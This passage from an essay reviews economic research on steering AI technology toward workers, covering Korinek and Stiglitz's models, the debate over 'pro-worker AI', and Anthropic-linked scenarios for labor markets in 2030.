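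The draft also claims that employers who face little competition for workers choose technologies that increase their power over wages, but the support for this is weaker. In the equations, these employers choose technology by the same rule as competitive firms. The examples are noncompete clauses and training that is of little use at other firms, and neither is an invention.

Korinek and Stiglitz add a role for unions and works councils (which represent employees within a company) to the three routes for steering in the 2019 paper. Workers often know how a new system would affect their jobs. They could also resist managers who automate because machines are easier to manage, even when this makes production less efficient.

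The 2021 draft also counts the non-monetary benefits of jobs as part of each person's welfare. People in this model supply the same amount of labor whatever the conditions, so firms don't have to pay more for unpleasant work and have no reason to improve it. Actual workers can quit, which gives employers some reason to care, so the model probably exaggerates the problem. The model's planner would give up some output for better jobs even if she could redistribute income for free, so this argument for steering doesn't depend on the cost of transfers. It also gets stronger as people get richer, because another dollar then matters less to them relative to the quality of their work.

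### The threshold: when labor loses its value

The 2022 slides concluded that labor-saving progress makes steering "increasingly desirable". In the 2025 version, steering still becomes more desirable as labor starts to lose value, but it becomes less effective beyond a critical threshold. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) likewise find that the welfare benefits of steering first rise and then decline, and that the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

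As wages fall, workers need larger transfers, and each additional dollar costs more to transfer than the last, so higher wages become a more valuable alternative. But as labor contributes less to production, the choice of technology can raise wages less, and if labor contributes nothing, steering can't raise them at all.

The automation model can illustrate this. Suppose the planner gives workers and owners equal weight and transferring an amount t wastes t², so a transfer of 0.1 loses a tenth of its value and a transfer of 0.2 loses a fifth. Capital is again 0.5, and the effective amount of labor falls from 0.5 toward zero. The gain from steering is the percentage rise in everyone's income that the planner would value as much as adding steering to transfers.

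| Value of labor (start = 1) | Tasks automated by the market | Tasks automated by the planner | Gain from steering | Share of output that owners pay in transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 63% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 75% | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 86% | 1.1% | 30% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 0.3% | 40% |

At the start, both groups earn the same, so the planner has nothing to correct. The gain from steering peaks at roughly 1 percent and then shrinks, while transfers keep growing. The gain is small partly because transfers are fairly efficient in this example. It would be larger with a more wasteful tax system, as the 2026 paper's finding about inefficient safety nets implies. The threshold also depends on how costly transfers are and how strongly technology affects wages, so a government can't infer it from wages alone.

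Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, also found that the case for intervention is temporary, but for a different reason. In their model, the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer move to other occupations, remain in the labor force. Once they retire, the best tax on robots is zero, because younger people can choose their skills with automation in mind.

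### Phasing out work

If labor becomes nearly worthless, society also has to decide whether people should keep working. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, study a planner who can allocate both work and income. As machines produce more and labor loses value, the planner phases out work, starting with the people who are least productive and least satisfied with their jobs. If one person produces $40 an hour and another $5, and both value an hour of free time equally, either gains the same from stopping, but society loses much less output when the $5 worker stops. Many welfare systems instead require people with low productivity to work in return for benefits.

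Korinek and Juelfs's advice changes as labor loses value. While wages are still an important source of income, they recommend steering technology to raise them, which reduces the need for redistribution. They would also pay benefits without requiring work. Some recipients would then work less, and the smaller supply of labor would raise wages for other workers. Once most people can't live on their wages, they favor an unconditional basic income for everyone.

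People who enjoy working could continue. Some might hold what Korinek and Juelfs call "nostalgic jobs", which exist because customers want a human even though a machine would be cheaper and better. The 2025 version of the joint paper similarly finds that if people like some work for its own sake, they keep doing it at a wage of zero, and the planner chooses technology partly to make that work more enjoyable. If they don't, work ends, and the planner considers only how technology affects the rest of their lives.

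This is far from the premise of the 2021 draft, that the economy should offer well-paying jobs to all able-bodied workers. Korinek and Stiglitz argued for that premise because large transfers may be politically hard to sustain and because jobs provide identity, pride and meaning. Korinek and Juelfs accept that work can have wider benefits, such as social connections and political stability, which could justify encouraging it for a time. But they conjecture that society would eventually find better ways to provide those benefits. Even then, large transfers might be politically hard to sustain.

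In the INET article, Korinek describes steering as a way to gain time to build new institutions. One of his proposals is a "Seed Universal Income", a payment to everyone that would grow automatically with non-labor income. Governments would need new ways to pay for it. Korinek and Lockwood warn that taxes on labor income, consumption and capital income may lose their usefulness one after another as AI transforms the economy.

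## The dispute of 2025 and 2026: can AI be steered toward workers?

Korinek now treats steering as a way to gain time while most people still live on their wages. In the INET article, he mentions public ownership stakes in AI companies as another way, besides a universal income, to share the gains later. He also suggests that applicants for public research funding could assess how their inventions would affect different types of workers.

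Such an assessment is only useful if someone can tell in advance which inventions favor workers. In 2019 Korinek thought that people generally have a sense of this, despite some hard cases. Two years later, in *AI and Shared Prosperity*, he and Katya Klinova proposed estimating how much demand for labor an AI system would create and how much it would displace, including the extra demand that arises because higher productivity makes society richer. The INET article reduces the problem to four questions, of which only the first is mainly about the tool: whether it makes workers more productive or replaces them, how much of the value it creates goes to labor, how much more customers will buy when the price falls, and whether the affected workers are rich or poor.

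### What counts as good for workers

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the most detailed recent attempt to answer these questions. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They distinguish five types.

| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
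|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their current tasks | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Improves an existing machine | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall |
| Takes over a task | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do a task | Fingertip blood-oxygen sensor | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents |
| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises |

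Only new tasks are unambiguously good for workers in this scheme, because expertise pays well only if it is scarce as well as useful. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards earn about $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

New tasks have historically been very important. More than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. But Acemoglu and colleagues also find that after 1980 much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation mostly displaced factory and office workers. A technology can therefore create a lot of new work without helping the workers it displaces.

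Under this scheme, Korinek's favorite example, an intelligent assistant that guides less-skilled workers through complex tasks, has mixed effects on workers. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a similar assistant for aircraft mechanics. It would help all mechanics diagnose rare faults, but it would also let novices compete for work that only experienced mechanics could do before. The only tool in their example that they endorse without reservation trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a job so few people do now that almost nobody could be displaced. They concede that such cases may be rare.

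Korinek could still reasonably prefer the assistant, because his planner gives more weight to people with low incomes and would accept some loss to experienced mechanics if novices gained enough. In a related objection, the economist Joshua Gans points out in *wtf is pro worker ai* that education also spreads expertise and makes it less scarce. Universal schooling removed the premium that people earned for being able to read when few others could, but nobody calls it bad for workers. A test that approves only technologies that leave nobody worse off is therefore too strict to guide policy, and a looser test requires a judgment about whose gains matter more.

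### Whether the tool or the economy decides

A more basic objection is that nobody can tell whether a tool is pro-worker by examining the tool alone. In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the effect on labor depends on how demand responds across the economy. For example, fertilizer automates none of a farmer's tasks, but people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper, so higher yields reduce the demand for farm labor.

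Whether a labor-saving tool reduces employment depends partly on how much sales respond to price. Suppose a tool halves the labor needed for each unit of a product, and the price halves too. If each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by about 0.3 percent, sales grow by 23 percent and firms need 38 percent fewer workers. If each cut raises sales by about 1.5 percent instead, sales nearly triple and firms need 41 percent more workers. These results are the same whether the tool helps people do every step twice as fast or does half of the steps for them.

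But if the tool does all the steps, no increase in sales brings the jobs back. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this outcome from a robot that installs cable. Tadepalli's argument is therefore strong for tools that take over part of a job and weak for machines that take over the whole job. Korinek worries most about the second group.

Demand can also shift in ways that are very hard to foresee. Tadepalli cites an essay by David Oks on bank tellers. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks but increased the demand for bank branches, which helped teller employment. The iPhone wasn't designed to imitate tellers, but it made mobile banking possible, so customers stopped needing branches and teller jobs disappeared. An official screening inventions for harm to tellers would probably have taxed the cash machine and ignored the iPhone.

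Tadepalli sorts the nine policies that Acemoglu and colleagues propose into two groups. Research grants, prizes and public purchasing try to change the technology, and he thinks they fail because nobody can certify a tool as good for workers. One of the paper's examples is a search tool for US patent examiners, which might make their judgment more valuable or let the patent office hire fewer of them. The other group changes incentives, for example by taxing labor and software equally or giving employees a voice in how firms use AI. Tadepalli considers these policies coherent but says they are really redistribution.

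This last point is partly a matter of definition. A tax change that makes hiring cheaper relative to software redistributes income, but it also affects which software is worth developing, and Korinek counts that as steering. His proposal to tax labor less doesn't require anyone to classify inventions, so most of Tadepalli's criticism doesn't apply to it. Gans thinks economists should first identify what the market fails to price, as they did with pollution, and he finds it hard to connect the proposed policies to any such failure. Acemoglu and colleagues name some possible failures, including the incentives of firms and developers and an ideology in computer science that favors automation.

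A tax on AI use would also avoid the need for classification. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, suggested a "token tax" at Harvard in September 2026, according to *Anthropic's Chief Economist Looks Ahead to the "AI Future"* (Zhao 2026, in Chinese). Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. McCrory compared the tax to carbon and tobacco taxes, as a way to discourage excessive adoption. But the tax would raise the cost of a system that assists the mechanic as well as one that replaces the mechanic, so it would slow AI use more than it would redirect it.

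### Changing what researchers work on

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, propose steering at an earlier stage. They argue that AI research puts too much effort into systems that work alone, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science. They also argue that researchers have neglected the technical problems that collaboration raises.

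One is to build what they call white-box agents, AI systems that show users their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they work. Unger and Narayanan ask readers to imagine that open-source software had never existed and that coding systems produced only finished programs in machine code. Programmers could accept or reject the result, but they couldn't read it, correct it or build on it. Unger and Narayanan think most professions are in roughly this position. AI developers lack the data to train systems whose work a lawyer or doctor could follow, because lawyers and doctors, unlike software developers, left no public step-by-step record of how they work. Speed is another problem, since a person can't really work together with a system that takes 20 minutes to answer each question.

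An advantage of this program is that it doesn't require a wage forecast for every tool. It would give employers a choice they may not have now, but it can't determine what they choose. Unger and Narayanan note that companies are already collecting records of how people work to automate that work. A system whose reasoning is easy to check might also let one lawyer supervise work that five used to do. Whether the other four find work would again depend on demand.

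Acemoglu and colleagues expect that employers would often choose collaboration, because an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, while an automated system has to be nearly flawless before anyone can leave it unsupervised. This seems right for unreliable systems, but the argument weakens as AI makes fewer mistakes.

*Directed technological change* (Susskind 2025), a history and critique of the wider idea behind steering, groups that idea's limitations as technical, political and moral. Korinek concedes much on the technical side. The INET article includes demand among its four questions, and in his model with Stiglitz, workers can become more productive yet earn less, and steering can lose its effect once labor loses most of its value. The model assumes a planner who wants to help workers and can choose the technology, so it doesn't address the political limitations in the same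 way. Real governments may steer in the opposite direction, as with the recent US tax cuts for equipment and software. On the moral side, someone must decide how much a novice's gain counts against an expert's loss, and the model takes that decision as given.

### Three scenarios for 2030

How much this dispute matters depends on how far AI advances. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which Korinek published in September 2026 with the economist Charles Jones and three colleagues at Anthropic, compares the possibilities using a model that divides the US economy into tasks. In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62 percent of workers. For each scenario, the economists choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much it saves per task, how often it replaces a worker instead of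 assisting one, and how many new human tasks appear. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
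| Total labor income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through the model. The median results were close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher than without AI. The model omits robots, financial crises and the loss of demand when displaced workers spend less. It stops in 2030 largely because advances in robotics could change the outlook after that.

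The economist Alex Tabarrok draws a fairly optimistic conclusion from the extreme scenario. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (2026), he stresses that labor income need not fall when labor's share does, since workers as a group still earn about as much as they would without AI. When he extended the scenarios to ten years, only the modest one required a net transfer to workers as a group.

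Income also shifts between groups of workers, by a large amount that the total doesn't show. In the extreme scenario, cognitive workers have fewer jobs at lower wages, and together they earn 31 percent less than they would without AI. Other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. To make up this loss, the government would have to transfer about 9 percent of GDP to cognitive workers, close to the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare. The model probably understates individual losses. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas displaced workers in the past have typically taken pay cuts of 10 to 20 percent when they found new jobs.

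Tabarrok thinks the adjustment would be easier than these figures suggest. Over ten years, much of it could happen through retirement, as older accountants leave and young people train as nurses instead. Governments could also shift taxes from labor to consumption. If workers receive 45 percent of income and account for 45 percent of consumption, each dollar of tax shifted this way saves them 55 cents. Governments have also paid large sums before. US unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent of GDP when it abolished slavery.

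The point about retirement is good, though it helps little by 2030. The other two are less convincing for displaced workers. A labor tax cut does most for people who still earn wages, including the electricians whose pay has risen by a third, and Tabarrok accepts that unemployed workers would still need payments. Both of his precedents were also temporary and smaller than 9 percent of GDP a year. The British case is not very reassuring, since the government compensated the slave owners and not the people they had enslaved. This fits Korinek's worry that people with little economic power may also lack the influence to get compensation.

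Even the stable total depends on how quickly the economy can add computers and other capital. The paper assumes that a 1 percent rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3 percent. If supply increases by only 1 percent, capital stays scarce, its owners keep more of the gains, and the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent lower than without AI instead of 9.7 percent higher.

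### How much difference could assistance make?

The paper's equations also allow a rough estimate of what steering could achieve. Suppose AI does the same 30 percent of tasks as in the extreme scenario, and saves as much on each, but always assists a worker instead of replacing one. The table compares the two cases. It leaves out unemployment and AI's small effect on research, which is why GDP rises by more than 32 percent in the first column.

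| Compared with no AI | Extreme scenario | Same AI use, but only assisting workers |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +43% | +21% |
| Average wage | +6% | +19% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 45% | 59% |
| Cognitive jobs | −23% | −7% |

Workers do much better in the second case. GDP grows less than it does under automation, mainly because automation leads firms to install far more capital, and some of the extra output only pays for that capital. Cognitive jobs still decline, so Korinek's model reproduces Tadepalli's point. When AI makes a task cheaper, customers want more of it, but in this model the added demand re-employs only half of the labor saved.

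I would not read the table as a forecast of what policy can do. It assumes that a machine that assists a worker saves as much per task as one that works alone, which may be false for many tasks. The model also treats the split between replacing and assisting as a feature of the technology, so it can't show which policy would change that split.

### What AI use looks like so far

Anthropic's Economic Index provides some data on that split by classifying conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* reports that about half of the use on the Claude website looks like automation, as does about three quarters of the use through the programming interface, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. If more AI use moves from chat into business software, the automated share may rise.

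In a related measure, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory look at occupations instead of conversations. They estimate the share of each occupation's working time spent on tasks for which people use Claude significantly at work, counting assistance at half the weight of automation. The average is 22 percent for cognitive occupations and 1 percent for the rest.

Neither measure shows whether anyone lost a job. A programmer who delegates a test to Claude may spend the time saved on other work, and this would still count as automation. Both measures cover the product of one company, which has a commercial interest in how people see the results. According to Zhao's report, McCrory thinks AI so far looks more like a technology that assists skilled workers than one that replaces them on a large scale. Employment data don't contradict this. The scenarios paper describes the effects on the labor market to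 date as relatively muted, with mixed evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Muted effects aren't evidence for one scenario over another, however, because nearly all of the divergence between the scenarios comes after 2027. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how fast AI's capabilities grow and spread through the economy.

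McCrory also observes that the people who have adopted AI are mainly highly paid and highly skilled. He therefore expects it to increase inequality among workers, even though it could help novices perform like experts. Korinek had hoped that intelligent assistants would raise the pay of unskilled workers. If mostly well-paid people use them, AI could complement labor and still widen the pay gap that Korinek wanted steering to close.
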